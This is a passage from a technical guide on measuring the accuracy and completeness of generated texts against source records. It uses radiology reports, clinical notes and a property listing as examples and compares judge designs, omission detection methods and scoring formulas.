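Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it accepts 48 per cent of the descriptions in a set of listings. The corrected share is (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.7, or 40 per cent. If the judge does no better than guessing, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Zabaleta and Lin required the denominator to exceed 0.10 and the confidence interval of the result to be narrower than 0.50. These limits are loose, since an interval covering nearly half the scale still passes. Of their 88 estimates, 69 passed, 9 were unstable and 10 had no usable basis.

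After correction, the best model recovered 30 per cent of the recorded evaluation results and 25 per cent of the limitations. Some models were much more precise, with up to 92 per cent of their extracted results correct, but they extracted little. An extractor that extracts so little would report many omissions in a long text that left nothing out.

The correction applies to the average over many texts, so it can't show which of the 48 descriptions accepted out of a hundred were wrong. It also relies on the judge making errors at the same rate on new texts as in the labelled sample.

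Soft reference values need checking too, because each is only one of several valid phrasings. Arda and colleagues' annotators made the original reference key by correcting drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers rebuilt the key for ten papers from GPT-5.4's drafts, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.67 to 0.93 and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.63. These scores include the fields compared by rule. The ranking of the other systems hardly changed.

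### RadMatch: ten attributes and a grade for each difference

RadMatch combines most of these options. It compares a generated radiology report with a reference report in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads each report separately and splits it into findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax". For each one, it records whether the finding is normal or abnormal, the side of the body, any change since an earlier scan, any measurements and a level of significance (critical, urgent, notable or routine). The level depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected an embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) and routine if nobody asked about it.

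Next, the model matches findings that describe the same abnormality in the same structure. One finding can match several, so "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" can match separate statements about the right and left sides. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" also match, because both concern fluid in the lungs, and their conflict counts as a single contradiction.

The last stage grades each matched group on ten attributes:

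| Attribute | What it covers | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Status | normal or abnormal | rule |
| Laterality | left, right or both sides | rule |
| Comparison | new, stable or worse since an earlier scan | rule and model |
| Measurement | sizes, counts and densities | rule and model |
| Location | the part of the organ | model |
| Extent | number and spread | model |
| Grade | severity or category | model |
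| Appearance | shape, margins and density | model |
| Diagnosis | what the abnormality is, and its cause | model |
| Certainty | definite, probable or possible | model |

For sizes, a rule flags any pair that differs by more than 20 per cent and by at least 2 millimetres. The model then decides whether the difference matters, for example because it crosses the 6 or 8 millimetre threshold doctors use to decide on follow-up for a lung nodule. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the generated report is partly right.

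The verdicts correspond closely to the five in the flat example. A group with no differences is a match, one with only minor differences is a partial match, and one with a major difference is a contradiction. An unmatched finding is an omission or an unsupported addition, but it doesn't always count as an error, because radiologists include or skip routine normal statements by habit. The main score is the number of errors at the critical, urgent or notable level.

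Three radiologists then reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports, 20 pairs each. They confirmed 98.5 per cent of its matching decisions and 93.6 per cent of the errors it had counted, but disagreed with it much more often about significance. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and decided 4 were not errors. They raised only 10 errors from insignificant to significant, so RadMatch overstated significance more often than it understated it. They also changed 12 of the 44 attribute grades that RadMatch had marked as minor or major.

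The radiologists saw each decision before they judged it, and only one of them reviewed each pair, so the confirmation rates may be somewhat too high. But the same conditions applied to matching and to significance, so they don't explain why the radiologists overruled so many more of the significance decisions.

### How much an error matters

Radiologists also disagree with one another about significance. For RadMatch, a language model rewrote 100 CT reports three times each and planted up to seven errors in each version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a group of four read each of the 300 versions without knowing what the model had planted. They logged 1,582 errors and called only 29 per cent of them significant.

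The developers measured agreement between the two readers with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Take every possible pair of reports and check whether both readers found more errors in the same one. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. (The version used here, tau-b, adjusts for ties.)

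Tau between the radiologists was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant errors. If there were no ties, two readers would put about 85 per cent of pairs of reports in the same order for all errors, and 70 per cent for significant errors. Part of the gap may arise because reports had on average only 0.77 significant errors, so a single extra one can change a report's rank. In RadPref, a collection of chest X-ray reports, three radiologists agreed much better, with a tau of 0.89 for all errors and 0.77 for significant errors. Radiologists agreed less about significant errors in both collections, but how much less depended on the material and probably on the definitions.

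In the CT readings, tau was also higher for hard attributes than for soft ones. It was 0.82 for the number of measurement errors, 0.59 for certainty errors and 0.58 for severity errors, though few reports contained any one of these types of error.

RadMatch's own count of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists, slightly above the 0.40 among the radiologists themselves. That is as much as can be expected, but the correlation is still modest.

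A written rubric probably makes importance easier to grade consistently. Fox and colleagues had models grade clinical details as critical, supporting or peripheral to a consultation. Without a rubric, two models gave the same grade to 66 per cent of 171 details, but kappa was only 0.18, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59 per cent agreement. The disagreement was mostly in one direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting. With a rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details.

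The rubric may not explain all of that rise because, as Fox and colleagues point out, the graders and the details changed as well. The models without a rubric were successive generations of one family, while those with it came from different families. Better evidence for the rubric comes from an independent clinician who applied it to 12 findings from a related study, choosing the same grade for nine and differing by one step on the other three. When the two models disagreed, Fox and colleagues used the lower grade, which keeps the list of critical facts short but may grade some facts too low.

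A letting agency could define a critical fault as one that would lead a tenant to visit or rent a flat they would otherwise have ruled out. By that definition, the invented lift is critical for a third-floor flat. The missing energy rating might be critical to one tenant and irrelevant to another, so the definition must also specify whose decision counts.

### Whether to leave soft fields out

Agreement this low is an argument for scoring only the hard fields. If a partial match counts as half, the same listing scores 6.5 out of 10 with the agent's verdicts on the two soft fields and 5.5 with the tenant's. The eight hard fields alone score 5 out of 8, whoever does the rating. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt has improved the listings by three percentage points needs a score that doesn't shift by ten when the rater changes.

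But leaving out the soft fields would hide some of the faults that matter most to readers. A tenant who travels across town to see a flat described as charming and finds peeling wallpaper has a fair complaint, even if the listing gave the exact rent and floor area. In the CT reports, errors of certainty made up 14 per cent of the errors the radiologists logged, more than twice the share of wrong measurements. If a developer tunes the writing model on hard fields alone, the score does not penalise flattering descriptions.

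Reporting the hard and soft fields separately avoids most of this problem. The flat would score 5 out of 8 on the hard fields and between 0.5 and 1.5 out of 2 on the soft ones. The hard score stays precise enough to compare prompts, and a large fall in the soft score can still be a reason to read the listings.

The evaluator should report the soft score alongside human agreement, measured on a sample that at least two people have rated independently. A judge that matches people 71.5 per cent of the time does about as well as a person if two people match each other 72 per cent of the time. If people agreed 95 per cent of the time, the same judge would need a better rubric or a replacement. Where people hardly agree at all, as with the publisher field in CroissantMiner, the evaluator should rewrite the definition and have them rate the sample again. If agreement stays low, the evaluator should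 leave the field out of the score, but can still show the listing's wording beside the record for someone to read.

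## Finding omissions and unsupported additions

Sometimes an attribute has a value in only the text or only the source, so there is nothing to compare. The listing for the invented flat omits the availability date and energy rating, and the record has nothing about pets. Whether a check finds these gaps depends on whether it starts from the listing or the record.

### Two directions of checking

One check looks for each statement from the text in the source record. For the flat, this finds the lift that doesn't exist and the claim that pets are welcome, which the record doesn't mention. It misses the omitted energy rating because the listing has no statement about it to check. The reverse check looks for each recorded fact in the text, so it finds the missing rating but misses claims about anything the record doesn't cover.

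*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be missed by checking a summary's claims against its source. The system turns hospital discharge notes for patients with a psychiatric diagnosis into a dated timeline and then into a shorter summary. A judge model compared the claims in 52 summaries with the timelines, found only five distorted claims in total, and gave every summary the top grade for faithfulness. A separate count of medical concepts showed that the summaries left out roughly half of those in the source. Many of these omissions were intended, since the instructions excluded laboratory values, allergies and routine examination findings. But the grade covered only the claims that the summaries made, so it would have been just as high if they had left out the main diagnosis.

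Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, tested for both omissions and unsupported additions. Small open models rewrote hospital notes. Gemini 2.5 then split a sample of the originals and the rewritten versions into short factual claims and tested whether each claim was entailed by, or followed from, the other version. The originals entailed 90 per cent of the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's versions, but those versions entailed only 59 per cent of the claims in the originals. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the first figure was still 90 per cent but the second fell to 31, so checking only for unsupported additions would have missed the greater omissions in long notes.

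When Llama rewrote the long notes in chunks of about 150 words, the rewrites kept 79 per cent of the original claims, but the share of their own claims that the originals supported fell to 87 per cent. Given only part of a note at a time, the model sometimes filled in context that another chunk would have supplied. The fact-check used a small sample and a single family of judge models, but another test also suggested that the rewrites lost detail. Classifiers predicted deaths in hospital about as well from the rewritten notes as from the originals, but were worse at assigning diagnosis codes.

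Systems can rank differently in the two directions. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2026) gave coding agents a short overview of a published research paper, along with its tables, figures and references, and had them write the full paper. Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 serious contradictions of the original per paper, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4. A separate check took a list of points that each section ought to cover and scored them from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully covered). Claude Code did better on this check, averaging 3.86 to Codex's 3.59.

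### One closed question per field, and a second pass

A fixed schema replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with one closed question for each field. For example, the extractor has to answer "What energy rating does the listing give?", and "not stated" is an allowed answer. If it answers "not stated" but the record has a rating of D, the comparator reports an omission.

The schema doesn't capture claims outside its fields, so a second pass is needed to find them. In this pass, a model receives the listing and the field names, but not the recorded values, and lists every factual statement that no field covers. It should work with statements rather than sentences, because "on the third floor, five minutes from the station" contains one claim that has a field and one that doesn't. As a safeguard, a program can flag any sentence that neither the extractor nor the second pass quoted.

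Each leftover claim is then checked against the whole record, including any free-text remarks. The agent's notes may well mention the station even though the schema has no field for it. A claim with no basis anywhere in the record is an unsupported addition.

### Notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues, whose audit found errors in every clinician-written reference note, also tested how well judges answer the open question. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools and uses one of the tested judges in its own service. They have published their prompts and the judgements on the test notes, so others can check the results.

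They first repaired the reference notes against the consultation transcripts, then made flawed copies of each repaired note, each with one error. The evaluation used 495 pairs of a repaired note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 293 pairs, had an addition in 95, and had an altered statement in 107. Removing a fact completely was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the later checks.

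The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether to check faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. All used the same GPT-family model, which answered without a reasoning step. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

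| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness | yes or no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
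| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

A judge that checks only faithfulness isn't designed to penalize omissions, so its low scores are expected. The results in the lower half of the table are more informative, because those judges were told to look for missing information and still did little better than chance.

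In practice a judge must assess a single note without a clean version to compare it with. The design in the last row flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be noise. The yes-or-no judges that also checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the clean notes.

Two of the designs showed the same gap when rerun with a Gemini-family model, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. One of them was also useful on single notes, flagging about 20 per cent of notes with an omission and at most 3.6 per cent of clean ones. The size of the problem therefore depends on the judge. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning caused the difference.

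People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors (between a quarter and a third of each). The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why judges miss omissions

A judge can quote a false statement and compare it with the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the text to quote. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, attribute the difficulty of detecting omissions to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model finds each piece through its "key", and a deleted line has no key.

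AbsenceBench gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list the missing items. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71 per cent. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and scored about 99 per cent on poems and at least 86 per cent on code changes. They did far worse at finding deletions. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36 per cent on average.

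These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they would have stood out in a poem or a piece of code. A placeholder also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better at this exact task. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator can't use placeholders to mark the gaps in a clinical note without already knowing where they are.

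Fox and colleagues tried five ways of improving the judge while keeping the question open-ended. Three of these are the choices in the table. On average, adding completeness to the instructions and asking for a score instead of yes or no each raised the omission score by 0.05, and asking eight times raised it by 0.04.

The fourth was to change the wording of the prompt for Composo's own judge, which contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help (0.52 before, 0.51 after). Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.56. The judge then flagged 26 per cent of the notes that had an omission, up from 13 per cent after the deletion, and still flagged 12 per cent of the clean notes.

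Finally, they used an optimiser, a program that rewrites a prompt using feedback on that prompt's errors. Its best prompt for judging whole notes gained only 0.004 on consultations the optimiser had not used, far less than the variation between runs.

Letting the model reason before it answered helped more. On 151 held-out test pairs, it raised one judge's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67. Scores for added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close. Reasoning also made one of the optimiser's earlier prompts useful. That prompt told the model to list the facts, then check them. Since current models normally reason, the table probably understates what a judge prompt can do today.

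### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues' own pipeline follows the same plan in separate calls. In one call, the model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. In a later call, it marks each fact as present in the note or absent. On the 151 pairs, the pipeline's omission score was 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 in three runs of the best design from the table.

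In a test of which part helped, an ordinary judge received a similar list of facts but still gave one overall score. The list raised its score for finding omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. The rest of the improvement, about two thirds, came from separate verdicts. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, so a single missing fact often left the score unchanged.

One objection is that the test may favor the pipeline, since the researchers also built the test by first listing facts from the transcript. They respond that a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and a single-prompt judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician co-wrote the paper, and a more convincing answer is that a simple fact-checking method scored 0.80 on the same pairs using different prompts and its own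 list of facts, made with a different model.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine. It tested how well models of increasing size judged proposed answers and how well they listed all the acceptable answers themselves. From the smallest to the largest model in one family, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48. If a model has to draw up the list, that is therefore likely to be the weaker step. A letting agency can skip it because its database already contains the list.

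Detection was still far from complete. A longer version of the pipeline graded each fact by importance and flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing. It caught 25 per cent of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7 per cent of the clean ones. When it also flagged notes for missing less important facts, it caught 59 per cent but flagged 36 per cent of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

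The longer pipeline was also worse at detecting added or altered content. It scored 0.66, below all eight designs in the table, because an invented statement does not remove any of the listed facts. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend running a faithfulness judge alongside it. For a listing, the field comparison and the second pass for leftover claims serve that purpose.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the text

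In 57 of the pairs, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The pipeline's rule flagged none of these notes. Most other methods distinguished them from their clean versions no better than chance, and extra reasoning did not help.

Suppose a clinical note has nothing under "Allergies", but the treatment plan says "avoid penicillin because of previous reaction". The correct answer to "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" is yes, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy section will miss the allergy. In about 90 per cent of the pairs with a full restatement, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the one removed.

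Here the fact is present but in the wrong place. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not yet tested this. A schema could have one field for "penicillin allergy, in the allergy section" and another for mentions elsewhere. Most property listings are too short to need this, but an agency might still require the rent to be in the headline.

The same ambiguity affects human and automated audits. In a companion study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 565 notes that three commercial products had written from recorded or scripted consultations. They re-examined 40 suspected omissions that their reviewing models had rejected, and found that the models had rejected about a quarter of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

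### When the text is silent

A text can leave out a recorded fact for good reason. The instructions in *CliniCIRCA* excluded allergies, so a missing allergy was not a fault in those summaries, though the same omission could be dangerous in a referral letter. The schema should mark each field as required, optional or excluded for each kind of text. An agency might require the energy rating in a full listing but make it optional in a two-line advertisement. The extractor can still record that an optional fact is missing without counting it as an error.

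*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses clinicians' past summaries to decide what a new summary should include. The training data came from 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's summary of the stay. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the other notes by whether its content appeared in that summary, and a much smaller model learned to predict the labels. For a new admission, the small model ranks the sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. A language model then checks whether a generated summary covers the top 100, and any sentence the summary doesn't cover becomes a candidate omission.

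Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 generated summaries. For comparison, they also reviewed ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence:

| | OmitEHR | Pipeline of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Top-ranked candidate only, confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |

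The two pipelines were about equally good at choosing a first candidate, so the advantage came from candidates further down the list. Lack of clinical importance was also the main reason for rejection. Of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, 179 were rejected by at least one clinician. Clinicians gave this reason for 146 of them, and for 66 they said that the summary already covered the point.

Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read whole records. They also included no decoys, such as facts the summary did contain, so it is hard to tell how readily the reviewers confirmed a candidate omission.

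An agency could use the same idea by counting how often its agents' past listings mention each field. But the counts would reflect the agents' habits as well as their judgement. Agents seldom advertise that a building has no lift, so an agency relying on the counts would treat that field as optional. The agency itself would have to make the field required, at least for flats on upper floors.

Error counts also depend on how strict the reviewer is. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 suspected errors twice. The model upheld 9 per cent when told to reject a suspicion wherever it could defend the note, and 79 per cent when given a lenient instruction. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard. Error counts from two audits are therefore hard to compare unless the instructions for both are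 published.

### When the record is silent

An empty field in the record doesn't make a statement false. The landlord may be happy to accept pets even though nobody at the agency asked. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai and colleagues give this situation its own label. A model extracts the claims from each section of a generated paper and sorts them into three groups:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the flat |
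|---|---|---|
| Supported | the source states it or it follows from the source | the deposit is two months' rent |
| Neutral | the source does not mention it and does not conflict with it | pets are welcome |
| Contradictory | it conflicts with specific information in the source | the building has a lift |

A coding agent with access to the original paper's files, including any code, then rechecks every contradiction and can change the label to supported or neutral. When the researchers checked 97 claims the system had labelled as serious contradictions, 96 per cent were real contradictions or fabrications. They did not look for contradictions the system had missed. The agent can't correct a false claim labelled neutral, because it only rechecks claims labelled as contradictions.

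Their count of hallucinations leaves out neutral claims, which is reasonable for a research paper, where a general remark about the field does little harm. But in a listing, "Pets are welcome" could bring someone with two dogs to a flat they can't rent. Neutral claims about the flat itself should count as unsupported additions, while a general remark such as "a deposit protects the landlord against damage" need not.

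The agency also needs a rule for separating neutral claims from supported ones. *One note in three* cites a study by a clinical documentation company in which the share of flagged content changed by a factor of nearly four when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. The agency could count arithmetic and plain consequences of recorded values as supported, such as "top floor" for the fourth floor of a four-storey building, and treat everything else as unsupported.

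Sometimes a source implies that something did not happen without stating it. Two of the three products in *One note in three* wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In one case, the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding although the clinician had said that an examination was not possible. The source record for a telephone consultation should therefore have "none" in the examination field, so that the comparator reports a contradiction rather than an unsupported addition.

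Other additions result from gaps in the source facts. The products also invented patients' identities and dates, but none of them had received a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied those details. Excluding these two kinds of error lowers the share of notes with a confirmed fault from 31 to 25 per cent. When an addition is unsupported, it therefore makes sense to look for the missing value. If the landlord confirms that pets are welcome, the agency can add this to the record, and the same sentence in the listing will then match.

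## Turning field verdicts into a score

Turning field verdicts into a score requires deciding which verdicts to count and what to divide by. The invented flat's hard fields, including pets, gave five matches, one contradiction, two omissions and one unsupported addition.

### Seven measures for one listing

Let M, C, O and A be the numbers of matches, contradictions, omissions and unsupported additions. These are the common measures:

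| Measure | Formula | The flat |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | M / (M + C + A) | 5/7 = 71% |
| Recall | M / (M + C + O) | 5/8 = 63% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Slot error rate | (C + O + A) / (M + C + O) | 4/8 = 50% |
| Accuracy on stated fields | M / (M + C) | 5/6 = 83% |
| Matched share of all fields | M / (M + C + O + A) | 5/9 = 56% |
| Share of texts with no error | texts with C = O = A = 0, out of all texts | 0 of 1 |

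The same listing is therefore 83 per cent accurate if the agency counts only the recorded fields that the listing mentions, and 56 per cent accurate if it counts every field. Accuracy on stated fields is easier to misuse, because a listing that gave only the correct number of bedrooms would score 100 per cent.

F1 looks like a fair compromise between precision and recall, but it gives omissions and additions only half the weight of contradictions, as Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, point out. One minus F1 equals

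(C + (O + A)/2) / (M + C + (O + A)/2)

which is 2.5/7.5 for the flat, or 33 per cent. The slot error rate, which they propose instead, is 50 per cent. They compared the two on the best systems in MUC-6, one of a series of tests of programs that extract facts from text. On the hardest task, F1 was 56.4 per cent, which implies an error of 43.6 per cent, and the slot error rate was 61.2 per cent.

The slot error rate divides the number of errors by the number of recorded facts, which is the same for every system, so each additional error raises the rate by the same amount. The rate can exceed 100 per cent. A listing that left out all eight facts and invented two would have a rate of 10/8, or 125 per cent. Makhoul and colleagues consider this reasonable because such a text is worse for the user than no text.

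*MUC-7 Test Scores* (1998) reports that the next test in the series used one minus the matched share. With this measure, additions also increase the denominator, so each new one raises the error by less than the last. If the flat's listing had five unsupported additions instead of one, the MUC-7 error would rise from 44 to 62 per cent and the slot error rate from 50 to 100. The agency should publish the four counts alongside whichever measure it prefers, so that anyone can calculate the other measures.

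### Weights for importance

All these formulas treat an invented lift as no worse than a wrong energy rating. Weights can correct this, but they also give the evaluator a lot of influence over the score. The flat's recall is 63 per cent without weights. It falls to 50 per cent if the lift counts three times as much as the other fields, and rises to 75 per cent if the rent and the bedrooms each count three times as much instead. The agency should therefore set the weights before it sees any scores.

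Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, developed weights for chest X-ray reports with the help of cardiothoracic radiologists. A language model extracts the abnormal findings from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and gives each a weight:

| Weight | Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent | tension pneumothorax |
| 0.5 | affects treatment, but can wait | moderate pleural effusion |
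| 0.25 | worth recording, needs no action | cervical rib (an extra rib at the neck) |
| 0 | expected or harmless | age-related wear of the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta gets 0 at the age of 75 but may get 0.5 at 25.

A finding with weight w that appears in both reports earns a credit of w × w/(w + e), where e is 0.5 for each significant error in the details, such as the wrong side of the body. The score is the total credit minus the weight of all false findings, divided by the total weight of the radiologist's findings. (A further formula keeps negative scores above −1.)

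Suppose the radiologist reports a tension pneumothorax with weight 1 and a moderate effusion with weight 0.5. One generated report includes both but puts the effusion on the wrong side, which earns half credit, and adds a nodule of weight 0.5 that the radiologist didn't report. It scores (1 + 0.25 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.5. Another report describes the effusion correctly but misses the pneumothorax. It has only one error but scores lower, 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, because the pneumothorax has more weight, since missing it could kill the patient.

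Baharoon and colleagues tested the weights on four sets of 50 reports in which radiologists had counted the significant errors. Kendall's tau with those counts was 0.77 to 0.80 for the weighted sum of errors and 0.72 to 0.74 for a plain count. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, but it appeared in all four sets. The final score did worse than either, at 0.61 to 0.71, perhaps because it also gives credit for correct findings, which the error counts leave out.

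Combining hard and soft fields in one score is unsafe, even with weights. Suppose each listing has eight hard fields and two soft ones, and a new prompt lowers accuracy on the hard fields from 98 to 93 per cent but raises it on the soft fields from 60 to 80. The combined score is 90.4 per cent both before and after. Yet the new prompt produces two more factual errors for every five listings, while the improvement in the soft fields may only mean that the judge rates the new style higher.

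### Averages, empty fields and conditional scores

A score for many texts can pool the verdicts from all fields, or it can average the accuracy of each field. Suppose 98 of 100 listings give the rent correctly. Only five of the flats have a parking fee, and one of those five listings gets it right. Pooling gives 99 out of 105, or 94 per cent, but the average of the two fields is 59 per cent. The pooled figure better reflects the accuracy of the facts readers will see, but it barely registers the writing model's failure on parking fees, which lowers the average sharply.

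Averaging over texts has a similar effect. If one listing has 19 of 20 fields right and another has two of four, the pooled score is 88 per cent, but the average of the two listings' scores is 72.5 per cent. MUC-7 calculated its overall scores from pooled totals. It separately counted fields that were empty in both the answer key and the system's output, so they did not raise the score.

Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025) show in *CRG Score* that counting such fields as correct can inflate accuracy. They labelled chest CT reports written by four models for 18 abnormalities. One model, RadFM, found only 550 of the 10,535 abnormalities that radiologists had reported. Its accuracy was still 78.6 per cent, because 42,401 of the 54,702 labels were negative in both the model's and the radiologists' reports. By the same calculation, a model that never reported any abnormality would have scored 80.7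 per cent, more than three of the four models tested.

Hamamci and colleagues propose a score that leaves out these shared negatives. A false alarm has a weight of 1, and an abnormality has a weight of (T − A)/2A whether the model finds or misses it, where T is the number of labels and A the number of abnormalities. Here that weight is about 2.1. With these weights, reporting nothing and reporting everything both score exactly 1/3. RadFM scored 0.335 and the best of the four models 0.368, so none scored far above a system that doesn't use the scan. Because the weight depends on how common abnormalities are, scores from different collections aren't directly comparable.

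Some scores cover a field only if an earlier field matched. For example, the size of a nodule can be compared only if both reports mention the nodule. But such a score doesn't count anything the model missed in the earlier step. In *RadMatch*'s comparison of report-writing models, the five best on a set of abdominal CT scans gave the right diagnosis for 64 to 82 per cent of the significant findings they described, but conveyed only 8 to 25 per cent of all significant findings without a major error.

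One of them, NV-Reason-CT, gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 matched findings whose size the radiologist had reported. If all 13 had been right, its accuracy on stated sizes would have been 100 per cent. The RadMatch team leaves out any attribute accuracy based on fewer than 20 pairs. Publishing the number of pairs beside each conditional score would let readers judge how reliable the score is.

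### Correct fields and correct records

When Rao and Callison-Burch tested citations, 83.6 per cent of the fields were correct, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were correct in every field. Some gap is unavoidable because one wrong field makes the whole entry count as wrong. The size of the gap depends on how the errors are distributed across entries.

Each entry had about 8.3 scorable fields. If errors struck fields independently, the share of perfect entries would be about 0.836 to the power of 8.3, or 23 per cent. The actual share was more than twice as high because errors clustered in the same entries. When the year was wrong, the venue was wrong 87 per cent of the time and the DOI 91 per cent of the time, as one would expect if the model had found a different paper or version. Title errors were more often isolated, and only a third of the entries with a wrong title also had a wrong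 author.

Clustering can also change how two models compare. Gemini 3 Flash got 88.9 per cent of fields right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80.4, but their shares of perfect entries were almost equal, at 53.6 and 53.0 per cent. Claude's faulty entries contained roughly 3.4 errors each and Gemini's about two. The two models would therefore be about equally useful to someone who discards every faulty entry, but Gemini's entries would take less work to repair.

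How large an improvement looks can also depend on the score. In a follow-up, a program fetched a database record for each paper, and the model revised its entry to match the record. The share of correct fields rose by 8 percentage points, to 91.5 per cent, and the share of perfect entries rose by 27 points, to 78.3 per cent. Most faulty entries had only one or two wrong fields, so correcting a single field was often enough to make an entry perfect.

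A letting agency with 20 fields per listing could get 95 per cent field accuracy in two ways. If the errors are independent, only 36 per cent of the listings are error-free, and someone has to check them all. If every error comes from using the wrong database row, 95 per cent of the listings are error-free and the rest are useless, but checking the address might find them. The agency should therefore report both field accuracy and the share of error-free texts. That share is comparable only between texts with similar numbers of fields, because each extra field adds another chance of an error.

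### The score as a target

A score can also decide which texts to keep. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, describe MedNotes, which writes clinical notes from coded patient records as training data for other models. GPT-4.1 drafts each note, and several evaluators compare it with the record. MedNotes accepts a note only if it meets four conditions:

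- factual accuracy of at least 0.95
- completeness of at least 90 per cent
- structural fidelity, or consistency between sections, of at least 0.67
- no critical hallucinations.

A high value on one measure can't compensate for a low value on another. This blocks the two simplest ways of cheating, because leaving out difficult facts lowers completeness and inventing details lowers factual accuracy.

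If a note fails, GPT-4.1 revises it using the evaluators' comments, for up to three rounds in total. Of 1,485 notes, 69.4 per cent passed in the first round and 91.4 per cent had passed by the third. MedNotes discarded the remaining 128. Revision fixed 87 per cent of the notes that had failed only because of a critical hallucination, but just half of the 16 that had failed only on completeness.

The same evaluators wrote the comments and decided whether a note passed, so it is hard to tell how much the revisions improved the notes. A physician read a small number of accepted notes and found them readable and grounded in the source, but often sparse. In another test, adding the synthetic notes to 100 real ones raised a classifier's accuracy at identifying note sections from 78.5 to 97.2 per cent. Fatehi and colleagues did not compare accepted notes with unfiltered ones, so the filter's contribution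 is unknown. Filtering may also skew the collection, since sparse or ambiguous records are more likely to be discarded.

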